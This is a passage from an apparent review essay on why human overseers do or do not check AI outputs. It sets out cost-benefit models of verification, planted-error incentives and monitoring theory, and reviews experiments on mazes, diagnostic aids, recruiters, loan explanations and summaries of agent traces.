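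Paying for accuracy can encourage checking, but it gets very expensive as systems improve. Suppose the bank pays a bonus for every file that turns out right, and the officer bears no other loss from errors. Checking raises her chance of the bonus by *p* × *d*, or one percentage point, so the bonus has to be worth 200 minutes' pay to justify a two-minute check. If the system's error rate falls to 0.2 per cent, the bonus must rise to 2,000 minutes' pay, and she will collect it on nearly every file whether she checks or not.

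Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under simple bonuses like this one, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Under more elaborate schemes that reward only accuracy, the payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer. The proof assumes that payments can't be negative, so it doesn't cover fines. A fine of 200 minutes' pay for each missed error would give the same incentive at little cost to the bank, but few people would want to work under it. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors and paying people for catching them, so that the reward for checking depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how many the system makes.

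### Relying, checking or doing the task oneself

An overseer who distrusts an output can also ignore it and do the work herself. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), a separate project from the study of highlighted code, bases its account on three options. People can rely on the AI, verify its answer, perhaps using an explanation, or do the task alone. They tend to choose whichever option seems to offer the most benefit for the least effort, and may weigh the options subconsciously.

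To compare the options, suppose the loan officer could work out each income herself in ten minutes and would also get 2 per cent of them wrong. The table gives the expected time each option takes, in minutes, including the hour lost to each error that gets through.

| System's error rate | Rely | Verify | Do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 2.6 | 11.2 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| 40% | 24.0 | 14.0 | 11.2 |

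Verifying is the best option only when the system's error rate falls within a middle range. That range shrinks as checking gets slower, and disappears once a check takes more than 5.6 minutes. Beyond that point, the officer should either trust the system or do the work herself, whatever the error rate. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) finds a similar limit for readers who can ignore, trust or verify an AI answer.

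Vasconcelos and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why so many experiments have found that explanations don't reduce overreliance. In one common type of test, people answer questions about a passage with the help of an AI's written explanation. Checking the explanation means reading the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question, so the explanation saves them almost no effort and gives them no new reason to verify. On a harder task, an explanation that is equally easy to check would save much more effort, so people should use it more. The researchers therefore predict that explanations will reduce overreliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to follow, and that higher rewards for a right answer will also reduce it. They tested these predictions with maze puzzles.

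The same comparison matters to a company deciding whether to buy an AI tool. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool can pay for itself even if people review every output, provided that checking an output takes much less time than producing it, as when software copies fields from a form. When checking takes nearly as long as deciding, as in work that depends heavily on judgement, the tool doesn't pay for itself.

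*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the three options formally, with a worker who also chooses how much effort to put into verification. Its formula for the value of verifying has the same structure as the basic rule but breaks *L* into parts. Catching an error is worth the difference between success and failure, multiplied by the chance that the worker can then do the task correctly, minus the effort of redoing it, so someone who couldn't fix an error gains little from finding it.

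In this model, workers switch abruptly between options. A small rise in someone's skill at spotting errors can move them from doing the task manually to handing it to the AI and checking the result, and a small drop in their efficiency at the task can move them from manual work to accepting everything unchecked. In the researchers' main example, the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time and the worker 75 per cent. A worker who is slow at the task and poor at spotting errors may still hand everything over and check nothing, because the saved effort matters more to her than the extra failures. Her employer cares more about the failures, and a slightly better AI can make results worse by leading more workers like her to stop doing the task themselves.

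Huang and colleagues also fit the model to a clinician who diagnosed 38 patients alone and then with AI. With AI the clinician took about a third less time, but got 15 patients entirely right instead of 17. The AI alone got 14 right. Under the model, the clinician caught only 9 per cent of the AI's errors, but a difference of one or two patients could easily be chance. The researchers present this as a way to estimate the model's quantities, not as a test of the model.

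### How long to check

The basic rule assumes that every check takes the same time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) instead lets a worker choose how many minutes to spend checking. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes five minutes on average, and each further minute is less likely to succeed than the one before. An error takes ten minutes to deal with if the worker finds it and 600 if not. With these numbers, checking saves time only if more than 0.85 per cent of drafts contain an error. The table applies Lijo's formulas to four error rates.

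| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

As the AI's error rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the finished work gets no more accurate. The worker searches until the chance of letting an error through has fallen to 0.85 per cent, then stops, so a better AI only lets her stop sooner. This exact result depends on the assumed pattern of searching, and Lijo shows that it doesn't hold under other patterns. But if people use a better system to save time, fewer AI errors still needn't mean fewer errors in the final result.

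All this assumes that the worker knows the error rate. If drafts are wrong 10 per cent of the time and she believes the figure is 1 per cent, she finishes about 12 minutes sooner on each draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once she or someone else has dealt with the extra errors. If she instead overestimates the error rate tenfold, she loses only seven minutes. She can't easily correct her belief. To be 95 per cent confident that checking isn't worthwhile, she would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors, and she won't collect that evidence if she has stopped checking.

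Lijo, an independent researcher, tested how false information about the error rate affects checking, using an AI reviewer rather than people. The reviewer had nine figures to check in each brief. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when they gave the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, up from none.

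### Attention as a cost

Economists who study *rational inattention*, an idea that goes back to work by Christopher Sims, treat attention as a limited resource. A person decides what to learn about and how precisely, and information that removes more uncertainty takes more attention. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. Someone who thinks an output is equally likely to be right or wrong has one bit of uncertainty, while someone who is 98 per cent sure has about 0.14 bits.

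This allows for partial checks, which the basic rule leaves out, such as glancing at only one panel. But entropy is sometimes an unrealistic measure of the effort of checking. By this measure, removing a 2 per cent doubt takes about a seventh of the effort of resolving a 50 per cent doubt, although a page of evidence takes just as long to read in both cases.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) uses this approach to study what people look up after receiving AI advice. In its example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 for the 10 per cent of patients with severe illness, 1 for the 30 per cent at low risk, and −3 for the 60 per cent it would harm. Without AI, the doctor investigates before deciding, and her decisions are worth an average of 0.364 per patient. Subtracting the 0.244 cost of investigating leaves 0.120.

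Now an AI system tells her, always correctly, which patients are severely ill. She treats those patients. Treatment is twice as likely to harm the others as to help them, so she leaves them untreated without investigating further. The value of her decisions falls by 17.6 per cent to 0.300, but she is better off because she no longer investigates. This harms the low-risk patients whom she would previously have identified and treated.

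In this example, the advice is always right and nobody is biased, but the advice still does harm because once people have the answer to one question, a different question is no longer worth asking. Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possibilities, such as an output being right or wrong, if the person interprets the advice correctly. They also show that making advice easier to interpret can make decisions worse, because people may then stop looking for other evidence. People who saw Villavicencio and colleagues' diagram clicked fewer links and searched less, which fits this pattern, although they were no less accurate.

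### Watching many displays

Researchers began to model how people monitor machines long before AI systems offered explanations. John Senders asked participants to watch several dials and press a button when any pointer passed a limit. He borrowed the signal-processing theorem that you must sample a changing signal at more than twice its highest frequency to reconstruct it. His participants looked at each dial at about 2.4 times its highest frequency, so a dial that changed twice as fast got about twice as many looks (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, *On Senders's Models of Visual Sampling Behavior*, 2020). He had only five participants, but a later study with modern eye trackers replicated the result.

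Senders also thought that how soon an observer looks again should depend on what they last saw. He compared the observer to someone reading beside a swimming pool while a baby crawls on the grass. The reader looks up sooner if the baby was last seen near the edge or heading towards it. An overseer should likewise return sooner to an agent that was about to change a live database than to one that was reading documentation.

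Christopher Wickens's SEEV model adds other influences on where people look. *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* describes its four factors: *salience* (how much something stands out), *effort* (the work of getting to it, such as turning the head), *expectancy* (how often new information appears there) and *value* (how much it matters to the task). Under this model, people are less likely to look at an explanation if it is behind a button, which raises effort, or if it has nearly the same wording in every case, which lowers expectancy, even if it would be valuable when the system fails.

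Wickens, Sebok and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between the model's predictions and how pilots divided their attention in a Boeing 747 cockpit. *Expectancy or Salience?*, a replication of Senders's experiments, supports the idea that effort affects where people look. How much people looked at each dial matched its speed less closely when the fastest dials were at the edges of the display.

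Expectancy may also affect *d*, the chance of noticing an error while checking. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) combined results from flight-simulator studies of unexpected events. Pilots missed 48 per cent of the first abnormal events in an experiment and 29 per cent of later ones, when they had some reason to expect trouble. If the loan officer's *d* fell similarly, from 71 to 52 per cent, her break-even error rate would rise from 4.7 to 6.4 per cent. As the system improved, there would be fewer errors for her to find, and she would notice a smaller share of them. But the difference in the pilots' results came from events they had to see through the window. For events shown on the instruments, which are more like an overseer's screen, they missed 41 per cent of both first and later events.

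### Queues

A minute spent on one file also delays every file behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, add this delay to the cost of checking. Their reviewer glances at each AI draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and reviews it only if that chance exceeds:

threshold = *θ* ÷ (*κ* × *K*)

Here *θ* is the loss from each hour the reviewer spends on one draft while others wait, *κ* is how quickly she finds errors, and *K* is the loss from each undetected error. A longer queue raises *θ*, so she leaves more drafts unchecked and spends less time on those she reviews. Some undetected errors come back as extra work, which lengthens the queue.

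In one calculation, drafts arrive at a constant rate, but risky ones become more common. Risky drafts take longer to review and cause more rework, so the queue grows, and the chance of error above which a draft gets reviewed rises from 10.6 to 32.9 per cent. A draft with a 25 per cent chance of error would be reviewed before the change but not after it. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real workplace. The model also assumes fixed staffing, whereas a manager who saw the queue growing could bring in a second reviewer.

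### Predictions that experiments can test

The cost-benefit account is too easy to defend after the fact. If overseers skip a check, one can always say that the effort must have felt too great. A fair test changes one quantity, leaves the others alone and records whether looking moves in the predicted direction. If people accept AI outputs mainly out of habit or deference to machines, cheaper checks and higher stakes should make little difference. The models make these predictions:

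1. Looking falls as a system becomes more reliable, once overseers have learned how reliable it is. In Lijo's model each person checks a little less as errors become rarer, while in the basic rule each person stops suddenly. Only records of individuals can settle which is right, because an average over many people would fall smoothly in both cases.
2. Looking falls as checking takes more time or effort, and beyond some cost people either trust the system or do the task themselves.
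3. Looking falls as queues grow, and the cases that overseers drop first are those that were only just worth checking.
4. Looking rises with the stakes, but only with the part of the loss that overseers expect to bear themselves.
5. Looking rises when an output surprises the overseer and falls when it matches what she already thought.
6. A score that separates risky cases from safe ones moves checking towards the risky ones. If people had been checking everything, the total falls. If they had been checking nothing, it rises.
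7. An explanation reduces overreliance more when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, and hardly at all when using it takes as much effort as doing the task.

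## Do people behave as that account predicts?

In experiments, people respond to the effort and benefits of checking. They accept fewer wrong outputs when errors are easy to spot or accuracy is rewarded, and they make less effort when they know the AI is good. But some people open the right evidence without noticing that it contradicts the AI, and others turn down a free explanation because they might not like what it shows. The effort of a check and the errors it would catch don't explain either behaviour.

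### Wrong exits from a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their version of the account in five experiments with 731 online participants in the United States. Participants had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation, usually the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

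Easy mazes measured 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The researchers measured how often participants accepted a wrong suggestion. Their estimates appear to be log-odds, because several exceed 1, the largest possible difference between two proportions. The table converts them to odds ratios. An odds ratio of 5.7 would result, for example, if participants accepted half of the wrong suggestions in the first condition and about 15 per cent in the second.

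| Conditions compared | People | Odds ratio for accepting a wrong suggestion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze and easy maze, no explanation | 85 | 53 | 13 to 240 |
| No explanation and highlighted route, easy maze | 170 | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| No explanation and highlighted route, medium maze | 170 | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| No explanation and highlighted route, hard maze | 170 | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
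| Written route and highlighted route, medium maze | 170 | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Written route and highlighted route, hard maze | 170 | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
| One-cent bonus and 50-cent bonus, hard maze | 114 | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

The highlighted route clearly helped in hard mazes but not in easy ones, which fits the prediction that explanations reduce overreliance most when the task is hard. But the support is weaker than it looks. Vasconcelos and colleagues count the result for easy mazes as confirming that explanations make no difference there, but the interval is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. The estimate for medium mazes leans towards a benefit. They also tested each level of difficulty separately and didn't test whether the benefit grew with difficulty.

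The evidence on the format of the explanation is stronger. The written version listed the AI's steps ("left, up, right" and so on) beside the maze. It contained the same information as the highlighted route, but participants had to trace each step themselves, and it was no better than no explanation. To make errors more obvious, the researchers also showed 15 people a version in which the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue. None of them accepted a wrong suggestion, even in hard mazes.

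### What people would do for money

In the bonus experiment, participants earned one cent for each right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The higher bonus reduced overreliance, as predicted, but by less than one might expect. Someone who thought that one suggestion in five was wrong would gain an average of 0.2 cents from a perfect check at the low rate and 10 cents at the high rate. At the experiments' usual pay of about 20 cents a minute, the smaller gain is worth less than a second of work and the larger about 30 seconds.

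If participants cared only about money, hardly anyone should have checked for a one-cent bonus. Yet multiplying the bonus by 50 seems to have had less effect than replacing the written route with a highlighted one. Participants probably had other reasons to get the answer right, and a few told the researchers that they enjoyed the mazes.

The final experiment measured how much 76 people valued explanations. They could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the second offer after each choice to find the amount at which people would accept either. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits, worth about two cents, for a highlighted route than for a written one. People therefore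 gave up more for explanations that saved more work, although someone might pay for a highlighted route simply to make the task more pleasant.

### Why the mazes are limited evidence about looking

None of these experiments recorded what participants looked at. Someone who accepted a wrong exit may have skipped the check, or may have searched a maze of 2,500 squares, got lost and given up. The highlighted route made checking both quicker and more likely to succeed, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from people deciding to check more often. The bonus experiment gives better evidence of this, because the bonus changed people's motivation but not the difficulty of the check.

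The explanations were also unusually good. A route through a wall proves that the suggestion is wrong, whereas a list of the data that influenced a loan decision rarely proves that the decision is wrong. Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues had registered two similar ones in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text, but they ended them early because the effects didn't appear large, and did not report the results. They suspect that even the harder version, with five paragraphs, was too easy to skim. They may well be right, but the strongest support for the account still comes from a task they chose after an earlier one had disappointed them.

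### Readings behind a click

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology directly measured which information people checked. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and named the fault. Tank levels, gas flows and graphs were hidden, and participants had to click on each one to see it for ten seconds. The researchers had worked out which readings someone needs to confirm each diagnosis, so they could compare those with the readings participants opened.

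In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults and then gave 42 of them an aid. They warned these students that the aid would be reliable but not perfect, and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then wrong once.

While the aid was right, the students opened an average of 93.5 per cent of the readings they needed. As predicted, they did slightly less of the check when it took more work: 97.6 per cent when it required two readings, 93.1 per cent when it required three or four, and 91.1 per cent when they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened. Over two hours they opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, with no clear drop in the essential ones, which looks like a sensible way to save effort.

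The students checked more than they would have if they had cared only about saving time. A wrong repair wasted at least a minute. With one wrong diagnosis in 19, trusting the aid every time would have wasted an average of about three seconds per fault, or perhaps six including the time to diagnose the fault again. Checking meant opening and reading several displays, which probably took longer. The students didn't know how often the aid would fail, but they had clear instructions to check and had just spent hours learning how. Instructions and training may keep people checking for at least an afternoon, even when it doesn't save them time.

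### What experience of failures changed

A second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 88 students, tested how people respond to an aid's mistakes. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already reported this experiment in *Misuse of automation* in 2010, so the two papers describe the same 88 people.

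One early failure had a lasting effect on how thoroughly students checked the aid. Among the students who saw 20 correct diagnoses, those who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others. The first group's trust in the aid slowly recovered, but they kept checking as thoroughly as before. When the wrong diagnosis came at the end, only 2 of the 44 students who had experienced an early failure followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

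This fits the account, since a failure is evidence that the aid makes mistakes. If the account is right, people should also check less as correct diagnoses accumulate, but the students showed little sign of this. Six of 44 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 5 of 44 did so after 20. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect, and two hours may be too short for a habit of checking less to develop.

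People also seem to learn about each kind of failure separately. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) analysed data from 23 engineering students, all of whom had been warned that the aid could fail. During training, the aid raised no alarm for two of ten faults for one group and worked perfectly for the other.

The group that had experienced the missed alarms later checked the system more often when everything seemed normal, opening about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the group that had only received a warning. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18 per cent of the first group failed to notice in time, compared with 80 per cent of the second. The second group learned from that one failure what they had not learned from the warning, and at the next missed alarm the figures were 18 and 22 per cent.

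But practice with missed alarms didn't make people check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Both groups opened about 60 per cent of the relevant readings, and 74 per cent of all participants followed a wrong diagnosis at the end. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, people who practised with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more but didn't watch more closely for missed alarms. An employer who plants practice errors should therefore include every kind that overseers need to catch.

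### Opening the evidence without noticing the error

Checking helped in these experiments. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, people who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent for people who missed it. But about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to reject it.

Manzey and colleagues found the same problem. In their first experiment, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every necessary reading. The fault wasn't especially difficult to identify, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid got it right. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace. This resembles the extra attention that physicians gave to the AI screen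 when its advice was unsafe. The result doesn't show that spending longer on readings helps people catch errors, because the students may have slowed down only after noticing something odd.

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as students had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Of the 11 who had accepted it, five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of them couldn't correctly recall what the readings showed. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much lower. Only one student remembered the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway. Of the 77 students who had rejected the diagnosis, all but four recalled everything they had checked.

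This behaviour can fit a cost-benefit account if opening a reading and thinking about it count as separate efforts. Clicking took little effort and the instructions required checking, so people may have kept clicking without making the effort to compare each reading with the diagnosis. But the three students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow may instead have seen what they expected. Either way, their click logs would have looked like those of careful overseers.

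### Recruiters who knew how good their AI was

Dell'Acqua tested the prediction about reliability with professionals in a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. The recruiters had to judge candidates only on mathematical ability, because the international survey that supplied the résumés had tested it, so he had a correct answer for each candidate.

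Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter one of three AI systems of differing quality, or no AI. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* gives the systems' accuracy as about 99, 85 and 75 per cent. Recruiters knew which kind of system they had, so they didn't need to discover its error rate themselves. He recorded how long they spent on each application and what information they uncovered in it.

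As predicted, recruiters with lower-quality AI spent more time and effort on the résumés than those with higher-quality AI, and were less likely to pick the recommended candidate automatically. They were also more accurate. Those whose AI was right about 75 per cent of the time did better than those whose AI was right about 85 per cent.

A simplified version of Dell'Acqua's model explains how a better AI can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a right decision is worth 100 points to a recruiter, and a full review always gives the right answer but takes 20 points of effort.

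| AI's accuracy | Expected points from following it | Expected points from a full review | What she does | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75 | 80 | Reviews | 100% |
| 85% | 85 | 80 | Follows the AI | 85% |
| 99% | 99 | 80 | Follows the AI | 99% |

The recruiter with the 85 per cent system is better off than the one with the 75 per cent system because she has saved herself the work, but her employer is worse off. Real reviews aren't perfect, so the employer's loss would be smaller in practice, and a good enough AI eventually makes up for it.

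Some of the recruiters' effort was wasted. The more experienced recruiters accounted for these results, because they were more likely to think for themselves. This helped when the AI was poor, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters. Overriding an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time takes effort and makes decisions worse. Perhaps experienced recruiters overestimated their own judgement, or found it hard to stop using it.

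Evidence from real lending suggests that motivation and fatigue matter outside experiments too. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026) uses data from a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make decisions after seeing an AI's recommendation. Officers added less profit beyond the AI's recommendations when their interests conflicted with the company's and when they were mentally tired. Judging them on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved reduced the conflict of interest but made the fatigue worse. Because the study measures profits, it can't establish whether tired officers looked at less evidence or used it badly.

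### Explanations that people would rather not see

If the only drawback of reading an explanation is the effort, people with more at stake in a decision should read it more. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found a case where they read it less. People recruited online acted as loan officers for a private American lender that was issuing real $10,000 loans. They considered two unemployed borrowers, one classified by an AI as low risk and the other as high risk. According to the experiment's registration (*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan, 2025), participants could follow the AI and approve one loan, or override it and approve both. Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people.

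Some participants received a fixed bonus, while others earned a bonus only if the loan was repaid. The amounts were 50 cents and one dollar, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the study. Many participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and an explanation of it. About 80 per cent chose to see the prediction but only about 45 per cent the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

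People whose bonus depended on whether borrowers repaid wanted the AI's prediction more often than people with a fixed bonus, but wanted its explanation less often. The gap in how often the two groups avoided the explanation was about 10 percentage points when the researcher pointed out that the AI might have used race and gender. The gap almost disappeared when he replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. It also shrank when he described the explanation as purely financial.

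This difference probably arose because the explanation could reveal something unwelcome. A dislike of reading can't account for it, because the explanation was available on the same terms in each case. When explanations showed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being non-white or female, participants were more likely to override its profitable recommendation. Altiorem puts the increase at 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6 per cent, which implies a rise from about 18 to 26 per cent. Someone who never opened the explanation could follow the AI and keep a better chance of the bonus without having to decide whether that was fair.

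Chan says this pattern is consistent with wilful ignorance, and other people seem to regard it as blameworthy. Altiorem reports that participants who could reduce another person's earnings took 51 per cent more when that person had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had influenced the AI. But the avoidance may have a more innocent explanation. People who wanted the loan repaid may have thought that information about race and gender wouldn't help them, while people with a fixed bonus may have felt freer to be curious about fairness.

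A defender of the cost-benefit account could count the discomfort of learning about bias as a reason not to look, but this defence is fair only if researchers measure the discomfort separately.

### Explanations that people undervalue

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict over fairness. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan, and could buy an explanation of the AI's rating. In an example from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the AI had rated the borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year employment gap. The explanation would reveal whether that was the reason.

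Participants first stated the most they would pay for the explanation. Then they learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants now had good reason to discount the AI's rating if it had marked the borrower down for the gap, but the rating might still be sound if the AI had some other reason.

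The following numbers are invented, but they show how large the difference can be. Suppose the gap causes half of such ratings.

| Reason for the high-risk rating | Chance of repayment if the reason for the gap is unknown | Chance of repayment if the borrower was studying |
|---|---|---|
| The gap | 40% | 80% |
| Something else | 30% | 30% |

Without the news about the certificate, a participant should predict default in both rows, so the explanation does not improve the prediction. With the news but no explanation, the participant should predict repayment and will be right 55 per cent of the time. With both, the participant can predict repayment in the first row and default in the second, and will be right 75 per cent of the time.

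Contrary to that account, the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6 per cent after they received the free information. It rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when the researcher guided them through the reasoning. Participants may have felt that they already knew enough to decide, and not considered how the two pieces of information would work together. They may have inferred from the guidance which answer the researcher wanted, so the rise is weaker evidence than the fall.

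Doctors and loan officers often know something about a case that the AI doesn't, such as why a patient missed an appointment or why a business had a bad year. If they make the same mistake, they will skip explanations in the cases where their own knowledge would make the explanations most useful.

### Economy, misjudgement or wilful ignorance?

The wish to save effort probably explains most of the skipped checks in these experiments. People responded as predicted to easier explanations, higher pay and a known error rate, and the Berlin students dropped the least useful readings first. The same motive can also explain some behaviour that looks careless, such as missing an instruction hidden in the explanation of an easy case.

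Wilful ignorance seems to be the smallest of the three on average. In Chan's experiment, about 55 per cent of people skipped the explanation, and a bonus for repayment raised skipping by about 10 points. If that increase was all wilful ignorance, it accounted for less than a fifth of the skipping. The true share could be higher, since people with a fixed bonus may also have preferred not to know. It could also be higher in lending, hiring or policing, where overseers' careers are at stake rather than a dollar.

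The role of misjudgement is the hardest to estimate. It clearly affected how people valued explanations in Chan's second experiment, and the Berlin students who had only heard about failures were slower to guard against them than those who had experienced one. But developers refuse a smaller share of a coding agent's commands as a session goes on, which could reflect either misjudgement or a sensible saving of effort. A developer who has approved 50 harmless commands may have correctly learned that most are harmless, may have wrongly concluded that all of them are, or may just be tired.

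Experiments could separate these reasons by changing one thing at a time:

| Reason for not looking | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Make the check quicker | People look more |
| Misjudged value | Tell people the true error rate, or show them how the evidence could change a decision | People who undervalued the check look more, and people who overvalued it look less |
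| Wilful ignorance | Remove the unwelcome content but keep the explanation as long and as useful | People look more |

A stricter test for wilful ignorance would show the explanation automatically unless the participant paid a few cents to keep it hidden. Someone who only wanted to save effort could ignore it for free, so paying would suggest that they wanted to avoid knowing what it said. Researchers should run such tests on working overseers, because most of the evidence comes from students and online participants who never had to justify a decision to a patient or a borrower.

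Tests like these would still misclassify the students who opened every reading but missed what it showed. To find such people, researchers have to plant an error and ask them right afterwards what the evidence showed, as Manzey and colleagues did.

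## Do people check more when the evidence is easier to read?

If people skip checks to save effort, designers should be able to increase checking by making the evidence easier to read. They can replace a long agent trace with a summary, link each claim to a screenshot that supports it, or list what the user asked for and tick off what the agent has done. They can also colour the doubtful parts of an output, as in the experiments on street scenes and code.

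In the studies so far, people usually preferred displays that made the evidence easier to read, and found them less tiring. Some of these displays also got people to look at more of the evidence. There is little sign that people caught more errors with them, though most of the studies were small.

### What people miss in an ordinary trace

The most detailed evidence comes from the three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. In each, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Its trace describes every action in words, groups the actions under short summaries and links many of them to screenshots.

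In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe website, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, participant and agent together got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10 and the aquarium passes in 10 of 12.

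Most of the errors were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed this assumption.

Some participants had checked too little. Four checked only when something in the answer seemed unlikely, and three had doubts but decided not to check. One of those three saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, said that this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted it anyway. But reading the trace didn't always help. In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for side dishes. The trace listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

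### Three shorter versions

For the second study, the researchers made three types of trace summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary explained the answer in a paragraph, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member would bring no guests. All three came with highlighted screenshots, and the full trace was still available.

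Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were right. The table shows their results, with counts calculated from the published percentages. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers | Times people consulted the full trace |
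|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 427 seconds | 4 |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 294 seconds | 2 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 542 seconds | 8 |

The specification did best, but each design had its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. The errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. The times also include thinking aloud and typing a reason for each judgement.

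People also took longest on wrong answers when they used the specification, and they returned to the full trace most often with this design. It separated the requirements from the order of events, and one participant complained that the context was "very torn apart". People may have caught more errors because they had to return to the trace to understand what had happened. The researchers similarly suggest that losing track of the process might make people think harder. If so, the easiest summary to follow may not be the best one for checking.

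The flowchart made it easy to follow how the agent had gone about the task. But across the designs, six participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible process and still misread a price. Developers run the same risk when they approve a plan and assume the code will match it.

Participants seemed to know that the summaries left things out. On average, they liked the full trace least of the four displays, but those who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first.

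### A specification linked to the trace

In the third study, 12 new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. All eight came with the ordinary trace and its screenshots, and four also came with a specification that had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross beside each requirement. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took participants to the relevant text and screenshot. They had about five minutes per answer.

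| | Ordinary trace | Trace with linked specification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper doesn't give the counts in the first two rows, but they follow from its percentages and averages. People caught no more errors with the new interface than with the ordinary trace. Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent only because people with the ordinary trace had rejected two right answers.

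People who caught an error did so about 15 per cent faster with the new interface, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. People who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, but the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. A real increase would matter a lot, because people who feel sure of an answer have less reason to keep looking.

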